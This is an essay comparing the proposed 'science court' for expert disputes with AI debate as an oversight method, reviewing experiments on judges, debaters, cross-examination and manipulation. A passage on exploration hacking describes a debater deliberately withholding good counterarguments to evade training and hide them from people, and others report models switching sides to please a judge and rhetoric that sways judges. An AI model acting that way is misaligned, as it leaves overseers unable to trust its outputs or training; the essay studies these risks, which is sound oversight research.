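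The missile-defence hearing, held at Dartmouth on 24 May 1985, examined President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, nicknamed Star Wars. Edward Gerry, a member of a team that advised Reagan on the plan, faced the physicist Richard Garwin, one of its critics. They agreed on fifteen statements. Kantrowitz told Mandel (1986, *Star Wars*) that he was "absolutely flabbergasted". The adversaries had spent the morning agreeing, so when the public session opened that afternoon "there was almost nothing to talk about."

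One agreed statement was that no workable defence could let an enemy place space mines within lethal range of its satellites. Another was that the programme was exploring possible solutions to every countermeasure raised in public. Supporters and critics could both sign the second statement because the work was under way but unfinished. Mandel, who admired the exercise, called these "hardly breakthrough propositions".

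Fifteen agreed statements also leave open whether the defence would "work", which depends on its purpose. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a shield that stopped 90% of the missiles would let through enough to do unacceptable damage. Robert Jastrow, a Dartmouth professor who supported the plan, replied to critics that an imperfect defence would still protect America's ability to retaliate, and so make Soviet planners hesitate. Sagan and Jastrow could have accepted the same estimate of the shield's performance and still disagreed about whether it worked. A referee could deal with this by asking what percentage of missiles would get through, but a technical answer would not have kept politics out for long. Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* reported that when the American Physical Society published a technical report on directed-energy weapons, people immediately read it politically.

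### What Mazur concluded

Mazur drew two lessons about framing from New York, Berkeley and Dartmouth. The first was that nobody had serious trouble separating factual questions from policy, and he called the continuing objection that this can't be done a "red herring". He claimed only that a referee can remove blatant values from factual statements, not that facts are free of values. Blatant values are the ones that lead people who favour different policies to report different facts. Values that both sides share can stay in the statements without doing harm. The second lesson was that opposing experts misunderstand each other, and when someone brings them together they disagree on much less than they had supposed.

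The finding about agreement is better supported. Becker, Marino, Garwin and Gerry were prominent figures in real controversies, and they had every opportunity to disagree. Some of the agreement was easy to reach, since Mazur acknowledged that a few disputes ended when somebody made a statement less extreme. But even the milder statement is useful to an official who has heard only the extreme version.

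The seminars are weaker evidence on whether fact can be separated from value. People who come to a seminar have already accepted its rules, and they don't stand to lose their land over the result. Kantrowitz ran the seminars himself, and Mazur, who judged them a success, had helped write the Task Force's plan. More importantly, the seminars tested whether experts can write factual statements once somebody has chosen the topic, while Casper's objection was that the choice of topic favours someone. Testing that objection would have required parties with different interests who could reject the agenda. Minnesota came closest to such a test, and the farmers there rejected the agenda.

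The New York exchange did not test Cranor's objection either. Becker and Marino did not state in their second list what level of significance would settle the matter, and Mazur stopped before any judge had to choose one.

### Three ways to set a debate

In most experiments on AI debate, researchers write the question and both answers, then assign one answer to each debater. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or merely supported exploratory research.

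The debaters were models trained to be truthful, and the researchers foresaw that such a model, if assigned a false statement, might interpret it so loosely that it became true. The two debaters would then hold the same position in different words. This is the reverse of what happened in New York, where vague wording kept two sides apart when they partly agreed. As a precaution, the researchers required each debater to argue a consistent line that fitted a broader claim, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They did not measure how often debaters drift without this rule. With the rule in place, human judges became more accurate and most of the AI judges did not.

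A consistency rule can hold the debaters to one reading of a question, but that may not be the reading the questioner had in mind. If both assigned answers are wrong, the judge must still choose one, so training rewards a false answer. The researchers avoided this by making sure one statement in each pair was true, which nobody can do when the answer is unknown.

In a second format, "open debate", one debater picks its position and the experimenters make the other oppose it. Kenton and colleagues used this format in 2024, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes it. The first debater is no longer assigned an answer it considers false, but the second may be. If both available answers are wrong, the first debater can pick the less bad one, but it can avoid defending a wrong answer only if the rules let it write its own. If the wording is ambiguous, it can choose whichever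 reading is easiest to defend. Its opponent can attack that reading, but has to oppose the answer even when the reading is fair.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* goes further and replaces the opponent with a critic. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the critic says whether it agrees. Neither may switch sides afterwards. The judge then rules only on whether the solution is correct, so both debaters can win or both can lose. For example, if the critic endorses a faulty program and the judge rejects it, both lose.

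This format handles wrong answers best, because the judge can reject a solution without having to accept a rival. Adding a critic made the judge accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often in three of the five debater-judge pairings tested. The other two pairings, both on code, showed no benefit. A critic can also object that a task has two readings, but the judge must still call the solution right or wrong. In these experiments, test cases or a hidden target grid defined what "right" meant.

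No test case can do that for a question of value, and none of the three formats handles such questions well. When sides are assigned, the judge's preference decides the winner, and training rewards that debater as though it had got a fact right. When debaters choose their own sides, a debater can improve its chances by guessing what the judge prefers. When a critic reviews a solution, the judge has to assess the solution against an unstated standard.

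Irving and colleagues allowed for values in debate. In their holiday example, the judge was the traveller, so the judge's liking for warm weather was a valid reason for the decision. This becomes difficult when the answer affects people other than the judge, or when a model has to predict what those people would want.

Values also affect how a developer weighs mistakes. For training, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. This policy is sensible for training, but it is also an example of what Cranor described, a standard of proof that depends on what people will do with the verdict.

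### "Is this code change safe to deploy?"

Suppose a company asks this about its payment software. The current version loses one order in a thousand when the network is slow. The new version retries the payment, which saves those orders but charges one customer in fifty thousand twice. The new version passes every test because none of the tests simulates a slow network. A better option, which nobody has asked about, is to add a check for duplicate payments before deploying the change.

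With assigned answers, one debater argues "safe" and the other "unsafe". The first may point out that the change passes its tests and loses fewer orders, while the second points out that some customers will pay twice, and both are telling the truth. Like Gerry and Garwin, they may agree on every fact, which leaves the judge to decide what "safe" means. The consistency rule would stop the second debater from retreating to "safe enough, if somebody watches it", but the judge would still have to decide whether a rare double charge matters. The second debater could mention the duplicate check, but only as a reason to vote "unsafe". The whole framing objection therefore still applies, because somebody else chose the question, nobody argues for the third answer, and the judge applies a threshold without having to state it.

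If one debater may choose its side, it will perhaps choose "safe" and define that as no worse than the current version. Its opponent must then argue "unsafe", and will probably define safety as no customer losing money. The judge will at least hear that there are two definitions if one of the debaters expects to gain by pointing this out. If the rules instead let the first debater write its own answer, it can propose the duplicate check. The third answer can then come out, but the opponent has to argue against a sensible plan, and the threshold is still unstated. A debater that wants to win now decides the meaning of the question the company chose.

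With a critic, the proposer submits the change and claims it is ready. The critic finds the slow-network fault and shows the double charge, and the judge can reject the change without anyone having to propose a replacement. The proposer can then add the duplicate check and resubmit. This largely solves the problem of the missing third answer. But if the proposer replies that the current version is worse, the judge has to weigh lost orders against double charges and must still answer yes or no.

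Mazur's remedy for Becker and Marino's first list would help in all three formats. Someone could replace "safe" with narrower claims, such as "the software will charge fewer than one customer in ten thousand twice" and "engineers can reverse the change within five minutes". The debaters could contest those claims, and the company could decide whether the numbers were good enough. Claims about software are also easier to test than claims about power lines, since engineers can simulate a slow network in an afternoon, while Becker and Marino's claims required people who had lived near a line for five years.

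But rewriting questions takes work. Mazur needed two rounds of letters to improve one list, and training requires a great many questions. A developer could have a model write the narrower claims, but that model would be choosing which harms to include, and Casper's objection would apply to it. If the second charge overdraws a customer's account and the list leaves that out, the company will not learn about it, even if the debaters argue honestly and the judge rules correctly on every claim.

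## Who argues, and whether the sides are matched

Even with a list of factual questions, a science court needed someone to argue each side. Jurs reports that Nelkin thought the Task Force's plan to select advocates as if they were contractors was untenable. One difficulty is that a side in a public dispute is seldom a single party. The Minnesota farmers had several objections to the power line, and a biologist chosen to argue that its electromagnetic fields were dangerous would have addressed only one of these objections. If the biologist lost, the farmers would have had little reason to accept the finding, because they hadn't chosen the biologist.

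Kantrowitz wanted the judges to weigh the quality of the science on each side and ignore the advocate's title and persuasiveness. This might stop a Nobel laureate from winning on reputation, but it helps less when an advocate overlooks a good argument. Expert judges might notice the omission, but a judge who supplied the missing argument would be doing the advocate's job, and Kantrowitz's second principle was to separate judging from advocacy.

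### Money, skill and reputation

Critics also complained that adversary hearings are extremely expensive. A grant for a hearing doesn't pay for the work each side brings to it. A power company can commission new studies and hire experts to check every document its opponents file, but a farmers' group usually can't. Unchallenged statements stood, so a side that couldn't afford to examine everything its opponent said would have conceded some of it by default.

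*Regulators and Experts*, a short 1977 article by Miller, notes that the experts who appear before federal regulators usually work for one of the parties and may give biased testimony, though Miller hoped such bias was rare. Miller knew of no agency that had acted on the Task Force's report and suggested a cheaper reform, letting experts cross-examine each other instead of leaving it to lawyers. Miller thought scientists would be more careful if a fellow specialist questioned them, and that the two would soon find out how much they disagreed about. Miller compared the rules of 22 federal agencies and found that more than half forbade cross-examination by experts and only the International Trade Commission used it often.

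Miller's plan would have reduced the advantage of having better lawyers, but it would not have changed who paid the experts, and some scientists are much better at asking questions than others. Miller also warned that experts might debate esoteric points with little bearing on the policy.

An expert who has warned the public about a danger for years also has something personal to lose by conceding that it isn't there. Nobody measured how much this mattered in a science court, but two episodes give a hint. In the 1977 fusion review, some of the critics assigned by officials changed sides, while Becker and Marino, who were defending their own published view of power lines, did not. The fusion critics probably had less to lose by changing their minds, but the two disputes differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

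### Who wants a hearing

Advocates for both sides also have to show up. Mazur observed that in every trial of something like a science court, one side wanted to take part and the other needed prodding. The eager side was always the one losing the policy fight. The winning side apparently reasoned that a hearing could not improve its position and might weaken it.

Mazur compared this with advice that, in a dispute, the owner of a patent that may be invalid should avoid an expert arbitrator, who will know exactly how weak it is, and take a chance with a judge who has no experience of the technology. The owner avoids the expert because he expects the expert to judge the patent correctly, not because he expects unfair treatment.

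Mazur concluded that these controversies are mainly political by the time they reach the public, and only secondarily, if at all, about scientific knowledge. That is plausible, but Mazur had evidence from only a few hearings and was guessing at the motives. Minnesota fits the rule only loosely, since the farmers, who were losing, set conditions of their own. A side that is winning because its evidence is better also has little to gain from a hearing, so an observer can't infer from a refusal that a side has a weak case.

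### The Kansas boycott

People may also refuse because they think the hearing itself would mislead the public. In 2005 the Kansas State Board of Education was revising its science standards for public schools. Religious conservatives held six of the board's ten seats. A local group proposed more than twenty pages of changes in favour of intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. The board's committee of scientists and teachers rejected these changes, as did twelve outside scientists. The board then arranged hearings in Topeka in May, invited each side to provide witnesses, and offered to pay the witnesses' travel expenses.

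Kansas Citizens for Science organized a boycott of the hearings, and mainstream scientists stayed away. They called the hearings a kangaroo court and argued that attending would lend credibility to the claim that biologists were seriously divided about evolution. They were objecting to false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparable when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. The objection was especially strong in Kansas because the Discovery Institute, the main organization promoting intelligent design, was running a campaign called "Teach the Controversy". Scientists disagreeing in front of a state board would have looked like a controversy even if one side argued badly.

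The boycott did not stop the board from adopting standards in November that presented evolution as a contested theory. Attending would probably not have stopped it either, because one member, Kathy Martin, said at the start of the hearings that evolution "has been proven false". The board repealed the new standards in February 2007 by six votes to four.

The Kansas hearings differed greatly from Kantrowitz's design. The judges were politicians deciding a policy, and some had announced their conclusions in advance. A neutral panel of scientists would have answered the complaint about a kangaroo court, but it would not have fully answered the one about false balance, because any two-sided hearing gives each side an advocate and a turn to speak. Somebody has to decide beforehand that a question is open enough to deserve a hearing, and that decision involves judging the evidence.

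The case also fits Mazur's rule poorly. Supporters of intelligent design had a majority on the board and wanted the hearings, while the scientists were losing there and still refused to appear. But the supporters had almost no standing among biologists, and appearing alongside scientists would have given them some. A side's standing may therefore predict whether it wants a hearing better than whether it is winning the policy fight.

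### When the operator supplies both advocates

Researchers who run an AI debate avoid most of these problems by using two copies of one model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters in 200 debates, with three turns of about a hundred words for each side. Nobody had to invite bids or persuade a reluctant party, and the debater defending the false statement had the same ability and time as its opponent. Only human judges were scarce, and the researchers collected 507 decisions from them, compared with more than 75,000 from AI judges.

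False balance also does less harm in training. Every false answer still gets a capable defender, but the only audience is a judge who knows that the operator assigned the sides. False balance would do more harm if a company showed such debates to its customers, because they could reasonably take two fluent arguments as a sign that experts disagree.

The two sides in a debate are equally skilled when they are copies of the same model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, instead held debates between four different models. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, Claude Sonnet 4 won about half, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash won fewer. Each model argued both sides of every question, so easier positions do not explain o3's success. Pairing different models can therefore produce the same mismatch as pairing a brilliant advocate with a mediocre one in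 court.

Turn order can give one debater an advantage even when the two are equally capable. Carro and colleagues ran some debates in which the second debater could read the first one's statement before replying, and others in which both wrote at the same time. When the debaters took turns, the second won significantly more often than chance in all but one of the six pairings. The second debater has an extra opportunity to attack and makes the last statement, which the first can't answer. The remedy is to have both debaters write simultaneously and then show the judge their statements in both orders. A public hearing could also use statements written simultaneously, but it can't easily present them in both orders because the judges would remember the first presentation.

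The two jobs may also differ in difficulty. In the design Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They want a proof that the second debater needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the first, so that the extra work doesn't grow explosively as the arguments get harder. Without such a limit, checking a case could take vastly more computing power than making one, leaving the second debater like a poor litigant facing a rich one. Debaters with different jobs may also become unequal in strength if training comes to favour the critic.

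Neither debater has a career at stake, but a zero-sum reward discourages debaters from admitting mistakes, just as concern for reputation can discourage scientists. Garwin and Gerry could spend a morning agreeing about missile defence because neither lost anything by it. A debater that agreed with its opponent on the decisive point would lose the round, and training would make such concessions rarer. Developers can change the rules to sometimes reward agreement, as they do when they let a critic endorse a solution, but nobody can change what colleagues think of a scientist who publicly backs down.

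### Whether models argue better for what they believe

The Task Force expected advocates to believe in their side. An operator who assigns sides will often make a model argue for something it would otherwise deny. If models argue worse for claims they don't believe, and if their beliefs are usually true, the honest side has an advantage.

Carro and colleagues tested the first part of this with questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each of the four models the same 300 questions five times, took its most frequent answer as its belief, and reworded the questions. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording. The models then argued both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

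All four models won more often when they defended the position they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But another model, GPT-5, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, without knowing which one matched the debater's belief, and usually preferred the one that went against it. GPT-5 rated those arguments as clearer, more relevant, and better supported with evidence and examples. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds.

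Both results could have a simpler explanation. The judge was also a language model and may have shared many of the debaters' moral opinions. A position the debater believed would then tend to win because the judge already agreed with it, even if the debater argued no better for it. The judge's record in the simultaneous debates is consistent with this. It favoured the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues attribute much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with judges known to hold the opposite opinions.

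Carro and colleagues also let the models choose which side to defend. Before some of the debates, they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. The models then often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched without a description of the judge. This is a good reason to assign sides when the judge's leanings are known, since otherwise both debaters may choose the answer the judge favors, even if it is wrong.

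Even if sincere debaters have an advantage, it would help the side arguing for the truth only when the models' beliefs are true. If both copies of a model believe something false, the copy assigned the truth must argue against its own belief, while the copy assigned the falsehood argues sincerely and gets any advantage that sincerity brings.

### Copies share blind spots

Two copies of a model can also overlook the same error. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI safety researchers that are themselves AI systems in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. These systems may share weights, training data and training methods, so their mistakes may overlap more than those of human researchers. If ten papers reach the same conclusion but share an unnoticed false assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper.

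A small calculation shows how much this could matter in a debate. Let *p* be the chance that a debater fails to notice a given error, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two debaters' failures, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they always coincide. The chance that both miss the error is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each debater misses one error in ten and their failures are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 in a hundred. The opponent then catches fewer than half of the errors that the first debater missed, although it catches nine in ten overall.

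These numbers are only illustrative. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect correlated mistakes but do not measure the correlation, and they write about researchers, not debaters. Debate has one advantage here because the opponent gains by finding a flaw. A copy told to attack an argument may notice something that the copy that wrote it had no reason to look for. But no instruction will help if the flaw depends on a fact that neither copy knows or an assumption that both make.

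Human experts have the same weakness when they were trained the same way. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves must travel through. Two such physicists could have argued before a science court about the properties of light, but both would probably have accepted that the aether existed, and the court would have recorded it as an agreed fact without examining it. Agreement between adversaries is good evidence for a claim when they had different reasons to doubt it, but much weaker evidence when they learned it from the same teachers. The same problem applies to copies of a model, which have learned everything from the same data.

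A developer could use models from different companies instead, but this brings back the unequal skill that Carro and colleagues found, and the models may still favor the same answers. When asked to choose between keeping a promise and obeying the law, the four models in that experiment, from three companies, consistently chose the law. A developer therefore has to choose between models that are more closely matched in skill and models whose blind spots differ more. The better choice depends on how often the models make the same errors, which someone would have to measure separately for each kind of task.

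### Arguments that neither debater makes

A debater may also fail to make an argument that it is able to make. Reinforcement learning rewards only what a model does, so it cannot reinforce a good argument that the model never tries. This can happen without any intent to hold back. A model may settle into a style that works fairly well and never reach a very different style that would work better, because every small change from the first style makes it do slightly worse.

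A debater could also withhold arguments on purpose. Buhl and colleagues consider a model that avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Their example is a debater that leaves out good counterarguments to hide them from people. This resembles the refusals in Minnesota and Kansas but is harder to detect. Everybody in Topeka could tell which side had stayed away, whereas a debater that withholds its best argument still appears and answers its opponent. If the opponent is a copy that withholds the same argument, the debater still wins about half the time.

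The usual signs of successful training don't reveal when both debaters are avoiding an argument. Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns from further training and for outputs that seem reasonable, but such a pair could pass both tests. They therefore ask for separate evidence, an "exploration guarantee", that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. In 2025 they did not know how to obtain a robust guarantee.

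One suggestion from Buhl and colleagues is to keep one debater fixed and train the other to beat it. If the fixed debater soon starts losing, it had been arguing below its best. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that it was not holding back, but only if the other debater searched hard for winning arguments. A copy of the fixed debater might share its reluctance to argue its best, and would then find nothing. Another suggestion is to let a model that the developer already trusts make many attempts and see how much its best attempt gains. This avoids the shared reluctance, but a weaker trusted model may be unable to find the arguments that a stronger one is leaving out. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will need new methods for examining what happens inside a model.

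They also point out that more exploration helps only if the reward is sound. The Kansas scientists had a similar reason to stay away, since even the best arguments in biology were unlikely to persuade a board member who had already declared evolution false. In training, the result is worse than wasted time, because a debater that explores more will find a judge's predictable weaknesses sooner.

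## Whether the better speaker beats the better case

Even if two equally able advocates appear and argue as well as they can, the judge sees only what they choose to present, and each is trying to win. Several critics of the science court thought this was reason enough to reject it. Jurs reports that Howard Markey, a federal judge, and Dorothy Nelkin both complained that adversaries put winning ahead of the search for truth. Richard Talbott thought scientists establish facts in nearly the opposite way. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, called adversary procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding truth because it gives priority to due process and neutrality over getting the right answer. Other critics said the court's supporters had confused a fair hearing with an accurate one.

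Part of Sofaer's complaint applies to ordinary trials more than to a science court. A criminal court excludes some reliable evidence and lets some guilty people go because it also has to protect the accused. The Task Force had no accused to protect, and it borrowed little from the courtroom beyond two sides, cross-examination and a neutral judge. Markey's complaint is harder to dismiss, because an advocate wins by convincing the judge and can do that without being right.

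### Disputes about truth and disputes about justice

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker turned this complaint into a theory in 1978. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that they classified disputes by what the parties stand to gain. In a "cognitive conflict", everyone benefits from the correct answer, so the parties want the truth. Their main example was scientific inquiry. In a "conflict of interest", such as two heirs claiming the same estate, one party gains at the other's expense, so the parties mainly want a fair share and a fair hearing.

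Thibaut and Walker then asked who should control the evidence. In an adversary trial, the judge decides the case, but the parties investigate and choose what to present. In an inquisitorial procedure, which is common in continental Europe, the judge also investigates and chooses the evidence. Thibaut and Walker expected a single neutral investigator to find the relevant facts more reliably, by following one plan of inquiry. They expected people in a conflict of interest to accept a decision more readily if they had presented their own case. They therefore wanted an inquisitorial body to settle scientific questions and adversary courts to settle legal ones. For the few disputes that combined the two, they proposed a separate stage for each.

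The two stages resemble Kantrowitz's separation of fact from value, and Thibaut and Walker, like him, wanted scientists to judge scientific questions. But they disagreed with him about who should collect the evidence.

An experiment that Thibaut and Walker ran with Allan Lind seems to support them. Participants gathered facts about a case and reported them to a court, either as a client's advocate or as a neutral investigator. The two groups were about equally diligent, but the advocates reported almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators reported favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportion. This is a good reason not to rely on one advocate, but a weaker reason to avoid having two, because a fact that hurts one client usually helps the other, whose advocate will want to report it.

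In another of their experiments, knowing how similar cases had ended influenced decision-makers under an inquisitorial procedure but not under an adversary one. An adversary procedure may therefore offer some protection against a judge's prior beliefs.

The theory also fits the science court's disputes poorly. In Minnesota, the cooperatives would have gained from a finding that the power line was safe, true or not, and the farmers from a finding that it was unsafe. The question was scientific, but the parties did not share an interest in the correct answer. A neutral investigator might still have served the governor better than two advocates, if the investigator knew what to look for.

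A person supervising a more capable AI system often won't know what to look for. The supervisor could appoint an AI as the investigator, but would then have a single adviser whose neutrality is as hard to check as its conclusions. Thibaut and Walker's preferred procedure therefore requires a trustworthy expert, which scalable oversight is supposed to produce.

Sevier tested a different part of the theory by asking members of the public what they thought the procedures were for. They associated inquisitorial procedures with accuracy and adversary procedures with fair treatment. They also accepted a tribunal more readily when its procedure suited the dispute. Sevier's earlier article, *Redesigning the Science Court* (2014), reports that litigants preferred a science court with features of both procedures and thought it more accurate than the alternatives. These findings would help someone design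 a court that people trust, but they don't establish that the court would be accurate, because nobody in these experiments compared its rulings with known answers.

### What rivals reveal

Kantrowitz replied to his critics that cross-examination would expose weak claims. *The Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977) compared scientific and legal methods of finding truth and defended Kantrowitz's model, with refinements. The best argument for their position came later, from economists who studied what a decision-maker can learn from people with a stake in the decision.

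Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published the central result in 1986, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They assumed that the parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose ten studies have tested whether a food preservative harms rats, and three found harm. The manufacturer wants to keep selling the preservative, a consumer group wants a ban, and both have all ten studies. The judge is trusting and believes the studies the parties present are typical.

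| Who presents evidence | Studies the judge sees | Share finding harm |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer alone | 7 that found no harm | 0% |
| Consumer group alone | 3 that found harm | 100% |
| Both | All 10 | 30% |

Neither party has become more honest in the last row. Every study helps one of them, so one of them presents it.

A suspicious judge who knows how many studies exist doesn't need two opposed parties. If the judge knows that the manufacturer has ten studies but sees only seven, the judge can assume that the other three found harm, so the manufacturer gains nothing by hiding them. Two opposed parties are most useful when the judge is too trusting to assume this or doesn't know how many studies exist.

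Hyun Song Shin compared the two procedures in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998). In Shin's model, an arbitrator either investigates alone or hears two opposed parties who may or may not have evidence. Hearing the parties leads to better decisions, even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. This is because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on whichever party is more likely to have evidence, and draw a conclusion if that party produces none. Shin's result favors the adversarial procedure, the reverse of what Thibaut and Walker recommended for questions of fact.

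Both results depend on evidence the judge can verify. Suppose the manufacturer says the three studies that found harm used contaminated samples. If the laboratories kept records, the consumer group can produce them and the judge can check the claim. Without records, the judge has only one expert's word against another's, and the more fluent expert may win. The contest also fails if the manufacturer ran the three studies privately, because the consumer group can't reveal studies it doesn't know about.

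The parties' interests must also be opposed on each piece of evidence. An eleventh study might find that the preservative does no harm but also doesn't preserve food. The manufacturer would rather not reveal that its product doesn't work, and the consumer group would rather not bring up another study that found no harm, so the judge may never hear of the study.

Irving and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment met the economists' main condition, because the debaters could not fake pixels. In most disputes between experts, the judge sees some evidence that cannot be faked and a great deal of interpretation. The disclosure models give good reason to expect that a contest will bring out the evidence, but much less reason to expect that the judge will interpret it correctly.

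### Pinning down a dishonest debater

Researchers at OpenAI examined how people argue over interpretation in the second half of 2019, when AI systems were still too weak to debate well. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates in which one person defended the right answer honestly and another defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew less than either of them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

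The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Their first format, an exchange of short free-form statements, did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. In a debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what that meant, then moved the discussion elsewhere with a new question.

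Dishonest debaters also did well when they chose how to break the problem down. They could then make a series of individually true claims that led to the wrong answer, while the honest debater spent the debate attacking their framework. This tactic is a problem for Kantrowitz's plan because a judge who rules on one statement at a time could accept every claim.

Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. The two debaters now wrote their arguments simultaneously, each making two to four claims, and then objected to parts of each other's argument. They conceded or contested each objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate on the last and narrowest round. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

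The stricter rules exposed a problem with vague wording. Suppose a dishonest debater, arguing that the water level will rise, writes that "the bubble makes the ice displace less water." This is true if it means less water than a solid cube of the same size would displace, but false if it means less water than the cube will turn into when it melts, and only the false meaning supports the conclusion. The debater can defend the true meaning when challenged and rely on the false one later. Such ambiguities were hard to avoid because claims in these debates had to fit into 250 characters and the judge was often new to the concepts.

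Barnes and colleagues' remedy was a form of cross-examination that no court could use. A debater can question a copy of its opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know how the debate went afterwards and can't consult the other copies. If the honest debater asks it "less water than what?", it can't tell which meaning will be convenient later. The dishonest debater must therefore either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater a fixed argument to attack, or risk inconsistent answers that the honest debater can quote to the judge.

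In a court, a witness remembers earlier answers and can keep a false story consistent. Developers can save and copy an AI system, so they can cross-examine a copy that doesn't remember those answers. The researchers could only approximate this with people, for instance by using teams of two. In the idealized theory, cross-examination extends debate from problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE) to a class believed to be larger (NEXP), which includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to read.

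Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination also helped in practice, though this is a weaker claim than that judges reached the 90% target. Their debates supported Kantrowitz's view that a dishonest expert dislikes precise questions, but ordinary questioning did not reliably expose one. The rules had to stop the expert from changing the subject or the meaning of a word.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

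If contests reward good speakers, judges might become less accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The questions were about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two debaters argued for different answers and could quote the story, and a program told the judge which quotations were genuine.

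Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI judges did so 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of an argument and choosing the one that a model rated most convincing. This selection ignored which answer was right, yet the judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

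This is strong evidence against the simplest form of Markey's complaint. In these debates, greater skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the debater with the wrong one. One possible reason, based on the disclosure models, is that a skilful debater is better at finding a passage that settles the question, and the story is more likely to contain such a passage for the right answer. The judge can then rely on the passage because the quotation is verified.

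The same explanation limits how far the result extends. One quotation can often refute a debater who misreads a story, but experts arguing about a physics puzzle or the safety of a chemical may agree on all the quotations and disagree about what follows from them. A more skilled debater in such a dispute could use that skill to make a bad inference sound good.

### Detective stories with added rhetoric

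In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested rhetoric more directly. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Over six turns, both sides described the scene, then argued their case, then replied. The debaters knew the whole story and could not invent facts, while the judges read only the debate.

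In one of the stories, a star quarterback disappears. His mother has locked him in a room at home to keep him from playing. She says she knew he was missing because his packed lunch was still on the kitchen counter, but the lunch is in his locker at school. An honest debater only has to notice this contradiction and convince the judge that it matters.

Liu and colleagues made one plain debate for each story, then rewrote one side's arguments and replies to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The four manipulations were leaning heavily on the facts introduced first, reasoning fallaciously, using professional-sounding jargon, and writing at unnecessary length. They made two versions of each manipulation for the true side and two for the false side, which produced 64 manipulated debates, or 68 including the plain ones.

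The researchers recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a comprehension check or read implausibly fast. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. Across the four kinds, manipulation moved judgments towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If manipulation made no difference, a result this strong would occur about twice in a thousand such experiments.

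The estimates for the separate kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, because only about 75 people judged each kind, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the manipulations work as a group, but it doesn't establish which of them are effective.

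Liu and colleagues calculated the 8.6 points by comparing how often judges chose the first speaker when that speaker was manipulative (66.9%) and when the second speaker was (49.7%). The estimate is about half the difference. In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with those debates, manipulation raised the second speaker's win rate by about 21 points but didn't raise the first speaker's. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that manipulation gives every debater the same 8.6-point advantage.

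The manipulated debates were also selected for their effect on AI judges. Six AI models judged every debate before people saw it, and Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated another. This selection probably makes the effect larger than it would be for an average attempt at jargon or padding. That matters less for AI debate, because training also selects arguments that sway a judge, and does so far more intensively. But Liu and colleagues told the models which tactics to use, so their results don't show whether models would discover these tactics in training.

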